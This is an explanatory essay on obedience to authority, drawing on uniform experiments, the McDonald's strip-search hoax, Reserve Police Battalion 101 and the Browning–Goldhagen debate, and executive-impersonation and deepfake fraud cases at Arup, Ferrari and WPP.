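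The woman wore clothes that conveyed no authority, business attire that conveyed the authority of status, or a uniform that conveyed the authority of a role. People complied most when she wore the uniform, and *Behaviour Change* attributes this to their seeing her as having legitimate power.

An experimenter also asked people why they had helped, and the researchers sorted the answers into altruism, compliance, unquestioned obedience and ambiguous reasons. They needed these categories because the woman's order included a good reason to help, so someone who handed over a nickel might have felt sorry for the driver and ignored what the woman was wearing.

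Status can influence people even when nobody gives an order. In a 1955 experiment, Lefkowitz, Blake and Mouton had a man cross the street against an automatic signal. Pedestrians broke the rule more often after seeing him do so than when he waited or was absent. They were significantly more likely to break it when his clothes suggested high status. *The Influence of Status on Pedestrians’ Failure to Observe a Road-Safety Rule*, by Gueguen and Pichot, describes those clothes as a suit, tie and hat. Gueguen and Pichot ran a similar experiment with 2,883 pedestrians and again found more violations when a high-status-looking person crossed first.

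The man in the suit had no authority over other pedestrians, but he led them to disobey a signal that applied to them. They may have assumed that a respectable-looking man would cross only if it was safe, or that the police did not enforce the rule.

### Information or command

Uniforms can also influence people even when the wearer gives no order. Sigelman and Sigelman (1976), in *Authority and Conformity*, watched 726 drivers at four intersections in Lubbock, Texas, where right turns on red were prohibited. Drivers made significantly fewer illegal turns when a uniformed person stood at the corner. Police1, a police trade site, describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the uniform was not from any local police department and had no badge or weapon. Farrar (1984), in *To Violate or Not to Violate*, observed 2,219 pedestrians at a crosswalk and found that a uniformed figure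 reduced violations while a person breaking the rule increased them.

Uniforms therefore had an effect in the same direction in several experiments, across different tasks and with both men and women wearing them. But these American studies date from the 1970s and 1980s, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

It is also uncertain how much of this compliance is obedience. The Lubbock drivers may have feared a ticket, or the uniform may have reminded them of a rule they already accepted. In Bickman's experiment, people who moved away from the bus stop may have believed the guard's claim about the law. If so, the guard persuaded them, and they might have moved just as quickly for a civilian whose knowledge of the law they trusted.

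People's willingness to give the dime is harder to explain this way, because a guard knows no better than anyone else whether a stranger deserves help. But his uniform may reassure people that it is safe to obey. A man in a sports jacket who orders a pedestrian to give money to somebody else could be running a scam with that person, and a guard seems less likely to be doing that.

A useful experiment would have the guard order people to do something pointless or slightly wrong, such as dropping litter, or tell them not to help the man at the meter. The uniform should have much less effect on obviously improper orders if it works mainly by suggesting what is proper, but it should still have a considerable effect if people obey the guard because of his position. Bickman's requests were too small and too reasonable to distinguish between these explanations. In a later series of telephone hoaxes,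 people did far worse things on the instructions of a caller who claimed to be a police officer.

### The restaurant calls

Between 1994 and 2004, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants across the United States, said he was a police officer, and got managers to detain and strip-search employees. Judge Acree (2009) wrote for the Kentucky Court of Appeals in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn, Donna J. Summers, and Kim Dockery* that the hoax had succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's restaurants alone. Detectives told WHAS11, a Louisville television station, that his calls had led to at least 70 searches.

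The call that led to this lawsuit came on April 9, 2004. Louise Ogborn, who was 18, had just finished her shift at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and had agreed to work another. At about 4:56 p.m., the assistant manager, Donna Summers, answered the phone. The caller told her that an employee had stolen a purse or wallet and described a suspect who sounded to Summers like Ogborn.

The caller had Summers tell Ogborn that managers could search her in the office, or the police would arrest her and search her at the station. Ogborn agreed to be searched in the office. The caller directed the search in stages until Ogborn had removed all her clothes, which Summers took out of the room along with her phone. Kim Dockery, another assistant manager, gave Ogborn an apron to cover herself and went back to work.

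The caller then asked for a male employee to sit with her. Summers brought in Jason Bradley, a cook, who spoke to the caller for several minutes before walking out. He told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, but he returned to work and took no further action.

The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work at the restaurant. Summers left him largely alone with Ogborn. Over nearly two hours, Nix humiliated, struck and sexually assaulted Ogborn as the caller instructed and encouraged him. Summers learned of the assaults only later. Throughout her detention, Ogborn objected, asked for her clothes and asked to leave.

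After Nix left, Summers asked Tom Simms, a maintenance worker, to take over. Simms and several other employees concluded that the call was a fraud. The caller had claimed to have a senior manager on another line, but that manager had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer. The call lasted more than three hours.

### Why some obeyed and others refused

The expert witnesses in the case agreed that a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority caused these events. That instinct cannot be the full explanation, because Bradley and Simms heard the same caller and refused.

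The caller drew Summers in gradually, much as Milgram's experiment drew in its subjects with rising shocks. She first called an employee into the office and only later left the employee undressed with a man who did not work there. Bradley and Simms arrived late, so they had no earlier steps to justify and could see at once how bad the situation was. But Nix also arrived late, and he went further than anyone. He may have believed he was helping the police, used the caller's authority as an excuse, or both.

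Bradley's refusal did not stop Summers, and he left without calling the police or challenging her claim that an officer was on the line. The hoax ended later, when several employees agreed that the call was a fraud.

The caller had deceived Summers into thinking she was helping a police investigation, and Acree noted that her severe distress began when she discovered that she had been helping a criminal. But believing that the caller was an officer did not settle whether a restaurant manager should strip-search an employee, and Summers seems to have let the caller decide that for her. This makes the case better evidence of obedience than giving a dime for a parking meter, though her belief that she was helping to solve a theft may have made the orders seem more reasonable.

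The caller threatened Ogborn with arrest, and her own managers, who had real authority over her, carried out his instructions. McDonald's argued that she had stayed voluntarily and consented to the search. The court rejected this, citing her repeated objections, the loss of her clothes and belongings, and the person guarding the way to the door. It also relied on a 1949 case in which a railroad inspector claimed to be a detective and ordered a man accused of stealing golf clubs into a car. The earlier court had held that the man could reasonably obey what he took to be an officer's command without first asking whether the officer had authority to give it.

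### What happened in court

Nix went to prison on felony charges after agreeing to testify against the suspected caller. Summers lost her job. She entered an Alford plea, which allows a defendant to accept a conviction without admitting guilt, and received a year's probation for a misdemeanor. In 2006, a jury acquitted the Florida security guard whom police had identified as the caller. WHAS11 reported that prosecutors had no recording of his voice and no witness who had seen him make the call.

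In 2007, a civil jury awarded Ogborn about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages against McDonald's. The jury also awarded Summers $100,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, because the company had failed to warn her about the hoax. The appeals court upheld these awards except for Summers's punitive damages, which it reduced to $400,000. Ogborn settled for $1.1 million while McDonald's was seeking a further appeal.

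McDonald's said it had warned its restaurants. In a statement published by ABC News as *McDonald's Response*, the company quoted a manual that banned staff from searching anyone and explained that no legitimate law enforcement agency would ask them to. But the court found evidence that the company's legal department had documented the hoaxes and that management had consciously decided not to train or warn store managers about them. The company had also trained its staff to cooperate with the police. A manager with that training who had never heard of the hoax could easily treat a call that seemed to come from the police as an exception to the rule against searches.

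Warnings about the hoax were public at least a week before the Mount Washington call. *Bizarre Hoaxes On Restaurants Trigger Lawsuits* (2004), a post on the legal blog Overlawyered, lists a March 30 *Wall Street Journal* report and an April 2 newspaper story about an industry warning. Some restaurants were already training staff to recognize the hoax. The appeals court accepted that proper training or warning would have prevented it from succeeding repeatedly. This is plausible, since an employee who knows the script can recognize it before the first search.

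### Why there is no obedience rate

Nobody knows how many managers the caller tried, so the restaurant managers' rate of obedience can't be compared with that of Milgram's subjects. Overlawyered's *Update on Ogborn v. McDonald's* (2009) claims that he would telephone dozens of restaurants before finding someone who believed him, but the post gives no source. A manager who hung up had little reason to report the call, while a strip search was much more likely to lead to a police report or a lawsuit.

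Seventy searches would be a 70% success rate if the caller made 100 attempts, but only 5% if he made 1,400. The known cases are consistent with either rate. They show that a few people will follow extreme orders from a stranger who only claims to be a police officer, but not that most managers would have obeyed. A caller who can keep telephoning new people may need only a few to obey, and criminals who impersonate executives to steal money can exploit this too.

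## Reserve Police Battalion 101 and killing under orders

In July 1942, the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit, ordered his men to kill the Jews of a Polish village and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. West German investigators questioned 210 former members of the battalion in the 1960s and early 1970s. Their records show how men got out of the shooting and what happened to them afterward, but historians still disagree about why the others went ahead.

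### Who the men were

*One Day in Jozefow* (1991), by the American historian Christopher Browning, used these records to describe the battalion and reconstruct its first massacre. The battalion had about 500 men, most from the Hamburg area. More than 60% came from the working class, including many dock workers and truck drivers, and most of the others were salesmen and office workers. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all the men had grown up before the Nazis came to power, in a city with comparatively few Nazis.

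Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men affectionately called "Papa Trapp." He had joined the Nazi Party in 1932, but the SS, the elite force that ran the police, never admitted him. His two captains were SS officers in their late twenties who thought him weak.

The regime had few soldiers to spare for its assault on the Polish ghettos, so it used police battalions already in the area, including Battalion 101, without selecting the men for killing.

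### The day at Józefów

On July 12, Trapp told his officers what they would do the next day in the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. The battalion was to send the young men to a labor camp and shoot the others, about 1,500 women, children and elderly people. One reserve lieutenant, who owned a lumber business, told Trapp's adjutant that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He got the job of escorting the laborers instead.

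Most of the men learned of the task only at dawn, when they gathered around Trapp outside the village. In tears, he told them he disliked the orders but that they came from above. He said it might help to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. A few witnesses recalled that he also accused the Jews of helping partisans or of starting a boycott of Germany. Trapp gave his men reasons to kill while making it obvious that he wished they didn't have to.

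Trapp then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. After a pause, one man came forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others followed. They handed in their rifles and waited for other work. Fewer than 3% of the battalion accepted the offer.

The others surrounded the village and drove the Jews to the marketplace. They had orders to shoot infants and anyone who hid, resisted or was too weak to walk. They shot the sick and frail, but most avoided shooting infants, and no officer intervened. The battalion's doctor then showed the men of the first company where to aim. Each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was about to kill, shot that person from behind at close range, and went back to meet the next truck.

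More men dropped out during the day. Several asked the captain of the first company for a different assignment, and he refused. Others asked the first sergeant, who put them on guard duty, and around midday he also released some of the older shooters. When the second company was about to join the killing, at least one sergeant repeated Trapp's offer. Nobody accepted it, but some men then stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Others asked to stop after killing one or two people, or missed on purpose until an officer excused them. Most had vodka to drink and kept shooting until dusk, by which time about 1,500 people were dead.

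Trapp spent the day in the village, weeping and complaining but insisting that orders were orders. In Milgram's laboratory, people obeyed less when the experimenter was absent or the victim was close, but most of the men at Józefów continued to shoot. The comparison is loose because Trapp's sergeants and officers were in the forest to supervise.

The battalion went on to take part in shootings that killed at least 38,000 Jews, and it put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp. In *Ordinary Men* (1992; closing chapter reprinted in *The Montréal Review*, 2024), Browning estimated that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

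### Browning's explanation

Browning thinks no single motive explains why most of the men took part, but he gives the most weight to conformity. The battalion had to kill the Jews of Józefów, but individual men could refuse to take part. A man who refused left his share of a horrible job to his comrades, who were his only company in a hostile country. They could also take his refusal as criticism. Most of the men who refused said they were too weak to shoot, not that shooting was wrong. This avoided an argument but confirmed their comrades' belief that killing took strength.

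This helps explain why so few men accepted the public offer while others found quieter ways out later. One policeman told investigators that he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Milgram had noticed that people prefer to say they obeyed rather than conformed, because obedience shifts the blame to somebody else. Browning therefore suspects that conformity mattered even more than the policemen admitted.

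Ambition also played a part. The lumber merchant and a self-employed craftsman both said they could refuse because they had businesses to go home to and did not need a career in the police. The men who shot did not say they had done it for their careers, though many stayed in the police after the war. The testimony is therefore better evidence about who felt free to refuse than about why the others killed.

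Deference to authority is harder to assess because Trapp was a weak authority passing on orders from a much stronger one. His men may have deferred to the distant leadership, or they may have complied because they liked Trapp and did not want to let him down.

Habituation helps explain the months after the first morning at Józefów, though it cannot explain that morning itself. Men who had shot all day there found later killings easier, and some began to volunteer. The work also changed, and in the deportations the battalion usually surrounded a ghetto while auxiliaries, recruited mostly from prisoner-of-war camps, did the worst of the violence. Years later the policemen were still horrified by Józefów, but they spoke of the deportations as if they had hardly taken part, often saying they had only stood in the cordon.

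Browning thinks that years of racist propaganda, together with the war, had taught the men to see Jews as enemies to whom they owed nothing. But he doubts that their political training turned them into killers. In about 200 issues of the weekly circulars for their branch of the police, he found only two items devoted entirely to Jews. The most thorough pamphlet on race came out in 1943, after the battalion had emptied its district of Jews, and ended by urging readers to have more children.

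### Goldhagen's explanation

The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the killers had little reluctance to overcome. He defended the book that April at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which published papers by Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier (1996) as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*.

Goldhagen argued that an unusually dangerous antisemitism had become normal in Germany during the nineteenth century. He called it eliminationist because it held that Jews were powerful and evil by nature and that Germany would be safe only without them. In his account, most Germans took this for granted by the 1930s, so when the state decided on extermination, its policemen thought the killing was right and necessary. If so, they were acting on what Kelman called internalization, and the order mainly gave them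 the opportunity.

His best evidence is what the men did without orders. One member of the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads, both at Józefów and later, that some had to stay behind. Photographs of the killings hung on a wall, and the men could order copies. A member of another police battalion said it had never occurred to him that the orders could be unjust, because he believed the Jews were guilty.

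Obedience cannot explain why guards kept killing after they were told to stop. On a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, one of SS leader Heinrich Himmler's adjutants told the guards to stop killing Jews and treat the prisoners well. According to Goldhagen, over the next three weeks they killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march and none of the roughly 600 other women. At Józefów, by contrast, men disobeyed orders to kill by leaving infants alive.

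Goldhagen also claimed that the killers would not have done the same to any victims whatsoever, and gave the Danes as an example. Browning replied that in January 1943 some men of the battalion were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and shot 12 to 15 elderly Poles, mostly women. During the shooting they learned that the policeman was only wounded, but they finished anyway and then went to the film. The shooting shows that they could kill helpless people who were not Jewish, though one reprisal is very different from a campaign to exterminate a whole people.

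Browning's second comparison within the battalion involved 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German culture. They probably did not shoot at Józefów, because they were escorting the laborers, but a German witness said they were present at every later action. Two of them published accounts that describe every act of defiance they could claim but never mention Jews. Browning infers that the Luxembourgers killed like the others, because they would have boasted of refusing. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on one witness's statement and omissions from two published accounts.

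### What is wrong with the interrogations

Both historians relied heavily on the same interrogations, in which the policemen described events from more than 20 years earlier to officials who might prosecute them. Many said they had not heard Trapp's offer or could not remember it. The policemen said little about antisemitism, and the investigators hardly asked about it. Admitting to hatred of Jews would have given prosecutors a motive, so we can infer little from the men's silence. In his 1991 account, Browning left open whether they were hiding their hatred or had not felt much.

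To guard against lies, Goldhagen excluded any testimony that excused the speaker unless other evidence supported it. He compared using such testimony to writing a history of crime from what criminals tell the police. Browning objected that this rule decides the question in advance, because a historian who throws out every claim of reluctance will find only willing killers. He cited a policeman who at first admitted only to a few deportations. Two days later the man came back uninvited, saying he wanted to unburden his conscience, and described how he had deliberately missed his fourth victim at Józefów, run into the woods and vomited.

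Historians who accept stories like this risk believing some that the men invented, but they would miss some true ones if they rejected them all. The man who came back is more believable than most because he gained nothing obvious by doing so and admitted to far more than he had before, though he can speak only for himself.

Browning and Goldhagen interpret testimony differently even when they both accept it. When policemen said that they had feared looking like cowards, Goldhagen noticed that they had not feared looking like friends of the Jews. He concluded that everyone in the unit agreed with the killing, since men who disapproved could not have pressured one another to take part. This goes too far, because each man may have disapproved privately and assumed that the others approved. Browning quotes a policeman who seems to have been thinking mainly about himself. The man had turned down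 the offer to be excused from the shooting because he thought he could handle it and because the Jews would be killed whether or not he took part.

Browning and Goldhagen also disagree about how many men refused. Goldhagen said the estimate of 10% to 20% had no basis in evidence. Browning answered with the testimony of Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter at a German police post in the town of Mir. Rufeisen had no reason to make the policemen look better than they were. He recalled that three of the 13 never went on expeditions against Jews and that nobody seemed to bother them about it. That is 23%, but with so few men the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 50%, so his testimony makes the estimate plausible without confirming it.

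### Kühl's organizational account

The German sociologist Stefan Kühl, in *Ordinary Organizations* (2014), rejects the search for one motive. According to the publisher's summary of the English edition, he allows that different men may have taken part because of coercion, money, belief in the goal, enjoyment of brutality or their comrades' expectations, but they all belonged to an organization that made killing part of the job. The publisher also states that members of state organizations carried out 99% of the killings of Jews in the Holocaust.

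On this view, the battalion's men had to agree only on turning up and doing what members do. Kühl's working paper *How normal Organization produce brutalities* (2009) also applies the idea to Milgram, treating the laboratory as a small simulated organization with members, a hierarchy and a purpose.

*Organisational reasons for the Holocaust*, a review of the book, describes it as placing largely known facts in a new framework. The framework makes sense of how easily the battalion coped with refusal, which the debate over motives tends to miss. The men who stepped out did other jobs, and others took their place in the forest. The lieutenant who would not shoot escorted the laborers, and his superiors later sent orders for actions against Jews to his deputy. None of this slowed the killing much. But membership does not explain why some men shot and others refused, since they all belonged to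 the same battalion. To explain that, a historian still needs the motives that Kühl sets aside.

### What happened to men who refused

After the war, defendants routinely claimed they would have been executed or sent to a concentration camp if they had refused to kill. Browning wrote that in 45 years and hundreds of trials, no defendant or lawyer had been able to document a single case in which anyone was punished this way for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

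Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, documented 85 cases in which Germans refused to take part in executing civilians or prisoners of war. None of them died for it, and very few suffered any other serious consequence. Deseret News reported in *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* that by 1995 he had found 135 cases and still no deaths. These cases come mostly from postwar investigations, which could have missed a man whom his superiors had secretly shot. But defense lawyers had a strong reason to look for such a man, so their failure to find one is strong evidence that executions for refusing were at least very rare.

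Some refusals were bold. Kitterman describes Albert Battel, an army officer who helped block the bridges into the Polish city of Przemyśl to stop a roundup, then took 80 to 100 Jews out of the ghetto and sheltered them at army headquarters. He received a reprimand and a transfer to the front, and the SS later took the people he had protected. Bernhard Griese, a police commander, avoided lending his men for an execution by insisting on a written order from his own superior. The security police shot the 365 victims themselves while he was away getting it.

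Nikolaus Hornig, a lieutenant who refused to have 780 Soviet prisoners shot, received the most serious punishment in these cases. He spent years in the Buchenwald concentration camp, although he kept his rank and pay. His main offense, according to the SS court, was telling his men that the law allowed them to refuse too. Browning likewise reports that men in killing units could abstain but faced a court-martial if they encouraged others to do so. The regime could tolerate individual refusals as long as they did not spread the way defiance did among Milgram's subjects when two peers rebelled.

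Men in Battalion 101 who refused to shoot faced modest consequences. One man got extra guard duty and no promotion. The lumber merchant went home to Hamburg that November and was later promoted. Officers occasionally pressured men known to refuse, and one officer put a man on a firing squad because the man had not yet taken part in a shooting.

Men elsewhere may have sincerely believed that they would die if they refused, and Kitterman says this was the conventional wisdom in the German forces. The men of Battalion 101 can hardly claim this defense, because they had watched Trapp protect the first man to step forward.

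Officers in other units also responded differently to the same order. In October 1941, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers*, an army battalion commander told his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. One complied at once and another reportedly refused. The third tried to ignore the order, but when it came in writing, he told his first sergeant to carry out the shootings, then withdrew to his office.

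### Does Milgram explain it?

Milgram believed that the same basic psychological process was at work in his laboratory and in the Holocaust. James Waller, a psychologist who studies genocide, thinks the two do not correspond well and gives four reasons. The evidence from Battalion 101 supports some of these reasons more than others.

Waller's first point is that the experimenter assured subjects that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, whereas the killers of the Holocaust knew they were killing people. This is plainly true of the policemen in the forest at Józefów, who could not have believed that their victims would survive.

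He also argues that Milgram's subjects had no prejudice against the learner, while the killers had learned to despise their victims. This also fits the battalion, and Browning quotes one of its lieutenants admitting to "a certain aversion" toward Jews. Some of what looks like obedience may therefore have been hatred that the men acted on once they had orders, much as prejudiced recruiters discriminated when a superior gave them a business justification.

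The third objection is that Milgram's subjects were often in anguish, unlike the people who designed and carried out the Holocaust. This objection applies less to Józefów, where men vomited, drank heavily and had nightmares, than to later killings. One lieutenant at first rushed his men away from Minsk so that they would not have to take part in a killing, but he eventually came to enjoy killing.

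Waller's last point is that the experiment took an hour while the Holocaust lasted years, so the killers had plenty of time to consider what they were doing. Trapp's men had only moments to answer his offer, but they then had months to ask for other duties. Most did not, and a quick surrender to authority cannot explain that.

Thomas Blass, who compared the replications of Milgram's experiment, thinks its findings may well account for the dispassionate official who sent Jews to Auschwitz as routinely as if they were potatoes, but not for the killers' more zealous and inventive cruelty. The men at Józefów fall somewhere between the two, since they were not officials at desks and many showed no zeal that day. Browning thinks Milgram's findings on distance and supervision also apply to them. More men dropped out when they were face to face with the killing, and some spared people when nobody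 was watching.

Milgram could remove one influence at a time and count how many people still obeyed. At Józefów, orders, prejudice and fear of losing face with their comrades all pushed the men toward killing. Trapp's offer removed only the direct compulsion, and most of the men still killed. A policeman who stayed in line that morning may have felt bound by the battalion's orders, agreed with them, or been ashamed to step forward, and he may not have known which.

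## Fraud by impersonated executives

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or colleague and instructs an employee to send money or data. An accounts clerk who gets an email that appears to be from her finance director can usually judge who sent it only by the name, the address and a familiar style of writing.

Fraud by impersonated executives is one of the most expensive kinds of online crime. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims, mostly in the United States. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from business email compromise at just over $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

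### How the fraud works

The criminal first learns who in a company can send money and whose instructions that person follows. Someone who pays invoices all day is a better target than an engineer, because a request to pay falls well inside what Barnard called the zone of indifference.

Next, the criminal needs to look like the right sender. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* says criminals do this by breaking into a real email account or imitating its address. A stolen account is harder to recognize, because the address is correct and the criminal can read any reply. The FBI suggests that companies put a banner on email from outside the company, but this would not expose a criminal using a colleague's real account. The FBI's current definition also covers phone numbers and virtual meeting applications, so the fraud no longer has to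 involve email.

The criminal then waits until a request for money will seem normal. In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri was about to complete a purchase when they received an email with instructions for wiring more than $1.3 million. The email seemed to come from the title company, which handles the paperwork and payment. The buyer was expecting to pay about then, so the criminal only had to supply a false account number.

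Finally, the criminal invokes the executive's authority to make the employee act quickly or secretly. Dr. Smith also rushed Hofling's nurses. Secrecy keeps the employee from consulting colleagues, which Rank and Jacobson's nurses were free to do. Neither demand is suspicious in itself, since companies do have urgent bills and confidential acquisitions.

Secrecy also gives the criminal time to move the money, because an employee who has promised not to discuss a payment is likely to discover the fraud later than one who mentions it to colleagues. In 2024, home buyers near Denver realized two days after wiring $956,342 that the instructions were fake, and the FBI helped stop nearly all of it. In a case from Singapore that year, a bank froze $5.1 million of a $6.7 million payment, but the criminals had already sent the rest to Spain and China.

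### What the employee has to believe

A clerk who pays a criminal impersonating a director believes she is obeying her company. She treats the criminal as having the director's authority, although he has no legitimate authority over her.

The criminal changes the clerk's belief about who is giving the instruction, so the fraud could be called persuasion by lying. But he does not have to convince her that the payment is wise, and a good argument for it might even make her suspicious, since directors don't normally justify invoices to the accounts department. If he explains anything, it is more likely to be something odd about the request, such as why she must not mention it to her manager.

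Unlike Milgram's subjects, many of whom plainly wanted to stop, the clerk sees no victim and usually has no opinion about the payment. Her compliance shows that people will follow an instruction without being persuaded of its merits, but it is much weaker evidence that they will act against their own judgment.

Obedience also explains some versions of the fraud better than others. An employee who pays a criminal posing as a supplier believes the company owes the money. She is not obeying the supplier, who has no authority over her. The home buyer in Missouri likewise trusted a professional to know the right account number. The FBI counts all of these as business email compromise and does not say how much of the $3 billion in losses came from employees following a fake executive's instructions.

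### Arup's video call

The best-known case happened at Arup, a London-based engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to the police account in the South China Morning Post, the message was about a secret transaction that had to be carried out.

The employee at first suspected a phishing email, but he dismissed his doubts after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). Everyone he saw on the call was fake, according to Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer quoted in Gangcuangco's *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*. The criminals had made the deepfakes, synthetic video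 and audio imitating real people, from publicly available recordings, Business Insider India reported, citing Hong Kong's public broadcaster.

On the call, the employee was told to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. He sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million; Fortune, 2024). All 15 payments had gone through by the time police received a report on January 29 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

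Arup confirmed in May that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* quotes the company's statement that they had not compromised any of its internal systems. The criminals did not need to break into Arup's payment system because they had deceived an employee who was authorized to use it.

The employee sensibly questioned whether the message really came from the chief financial officer, and was satisfied when he saw the man on his screen. Whether Arup should be making a secret transaction was a separate question, which finance staff normally leave to the chief financial officer. The criminals used artificial intelligence to imitate someone with authority, not to produce an unusually convincing argument.

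The other fake colleagues on the Arup call probably helped the fraud succeed. In Milgram's experiments, obedient companions raised obedience only slightly, but the fake colleagues also served as evidence that the call was real. Someone who suspects that one caller is an impostor may not consider that the whole meeting could be fake.

The employee also had much more time to reconsider than Milgram's subjects did, and he could have stopped after any of the transfers without an experimenter beside him urging him to continue. But he had less reason to stop, because each payment looked like part of a task he had already accepted and, unlike Milgram's subjects, he heard nobody crying out in the next room. It is therefore risky to treat his persistence as a sign of unusual obedience, since he believed he was doing his job.

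### Ferrari and WPP

In July 2024, an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a confidentiality agreement, and asked for "utmost discretion." The sender also claimed that the market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew about the deal, which made it sound as if other authorities had accepted it. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases this account on the messages and on people familiar with the episode. Ferrari declined to comment.

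The messages came from an unfamiliar number, and the profile picture was not Vigna's usual one. On the phone, the criminal said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential. He said the deal might run into problems connected with China and needed a currency-hedge transaction. The cloned voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation.

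He apologized, said he needed to confirm the caller's identity, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* gives the same account of the question and how the call ended.

The odd number and strange intonation made the executive suspicious, but neither proved anything, since people sometimes call from other phones and a bad connection can make anyone sound mechanical. The question was a much better test because it would have worked even if the voice had been perfect. It also let him check the caller's identity without challenging Vigna's judgment about the acquisition, an easy way out that Milgram's subjects did not have. If the caller had been Vigna, he could have named the book and continued the conversation.

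A question like this works only if the employee and the executive share a memory that the criminal cannot look up. The Ferrari executive knew Vigna well enough to get reading advice from him, but an employee in Hong Kong may never have spoken privately with a chief financial officer in Britain. A criminal who has taken over an executive's mailbox may also find the answer there. Companies therefore usually need a check that any employee can use with any executive, such as calling back on a known number.

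Criminals had already tried something similar at the advertising group WPP, in a case that became public in May 2024. According to TechInformed, they set up a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with another senior executive. During the meeting they played a clone of Read's voice and YouTube footage of him, and posed as him in the chat window. They asked the executive to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details. Read later told WPP's leaders that the attackers had failed.

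The targets at Ferrari and WPP were senior executives, while the victim at Arup worked in a finance department. Senior people may find it easier to question a chief executive, or may know better how he behaves. But three cases are too few to show that rank makes the difference, and the criminals also used different methods. The Arup employee saw several familiar faces, while the Ferrari executive heard only a voice.

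### Recognizing a fake

Employees may soon be unable to rely on noticing that something is wrong. Lepido wrote in July 2024 that these tools had not yet caused the widespread deception many people had warned about, but Stefano Zanero, a cybersecurity professor he interviewed, thought it was only a matter of time before they became extremely accurate. In 2026 the FBI described synthetic content as increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make, though it did not measure how often people recognize such content.

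A listening test could measure how well people recognize fake voices, but the score might overstate how well they would do at work. Test subjects know that some voices are fake and listen for flaws, whereas an employee taking a call from her director is usually listening to what he wants. The connection may also be poor, and he may be telling her that the matter is urgent.

Even an employee who is good at recognizing fake voices can be wrong most of the times she suspects a caller, because nearly all of her calls from executives are real. Suppose she receives 1,000 such calls, one of them fake, and that she has a 90% chance of recognizing a fake but wrongly suspects 5% of real callers. She would then suspect about 50 real callers (999 × 0.05) and, on average, 0.9 fake ones (1 × 0.9), so only about one suspicion in 57 would be correct.

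These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. When fakes are rare, most suspicions are false alarms, and an employee who acts on them will often be questioning her real boss. She could easily learn to ignore her doubts, which makes the Arup employee's mistake more understandable. She needs a simple way to check whether a particular suspicion is right, like the one the Ferrari executive had.

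### A city's payment in 2025

A bank can sometimes stop the fraud after the employee has paid. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to business email compromise. The FBI team that helps banks freeze stolen money found that the payment had gone to the same account that received the Missouri home buyer's $1.3 million in March.

The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of the earlier case, and it asked the city's bank to confirm that the payment instructions were valid. The instructions turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the $6 million. The check worked because it did not depend on anyone at the city office becoming suspicious.

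The owner of the receiving account was also a victim. In a separate scam, someone had sent him too much money and told him to pass on $1 million to an account in Hong Kong. The criminals had people following their instructions at both ends of the payment, and neither the buyer nor the account's owner had to know what the money was really for.

### What the losses show

The table combines the FBI's figures for 2025 with comparable FBI figures for earlier years. The last column shows the average loss per complaint.

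| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Losses per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Complaints of business email compromise barely changed from 2022 to 2024, then rose by about 16% in 2025. Losses from it rose by 10% in 2025 and by 11% over the whole period, before allowing for inflation. Reported losses from all internet crime roughly doubled over the same period, from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion, so the share due to business email compromise fell from about 27% to 15%.

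Business email compromise is still unusually costly for each victim, partly because the criminals target people whose job is to move large sums. The average loss in 2025 was about six times the $20,699 average across all complaints to the center. Wire transfers and similar bank payments made up 86% of the reported transactions in this kind of fraud, while victims of investment fraud mostly paid in cryptocurrency.

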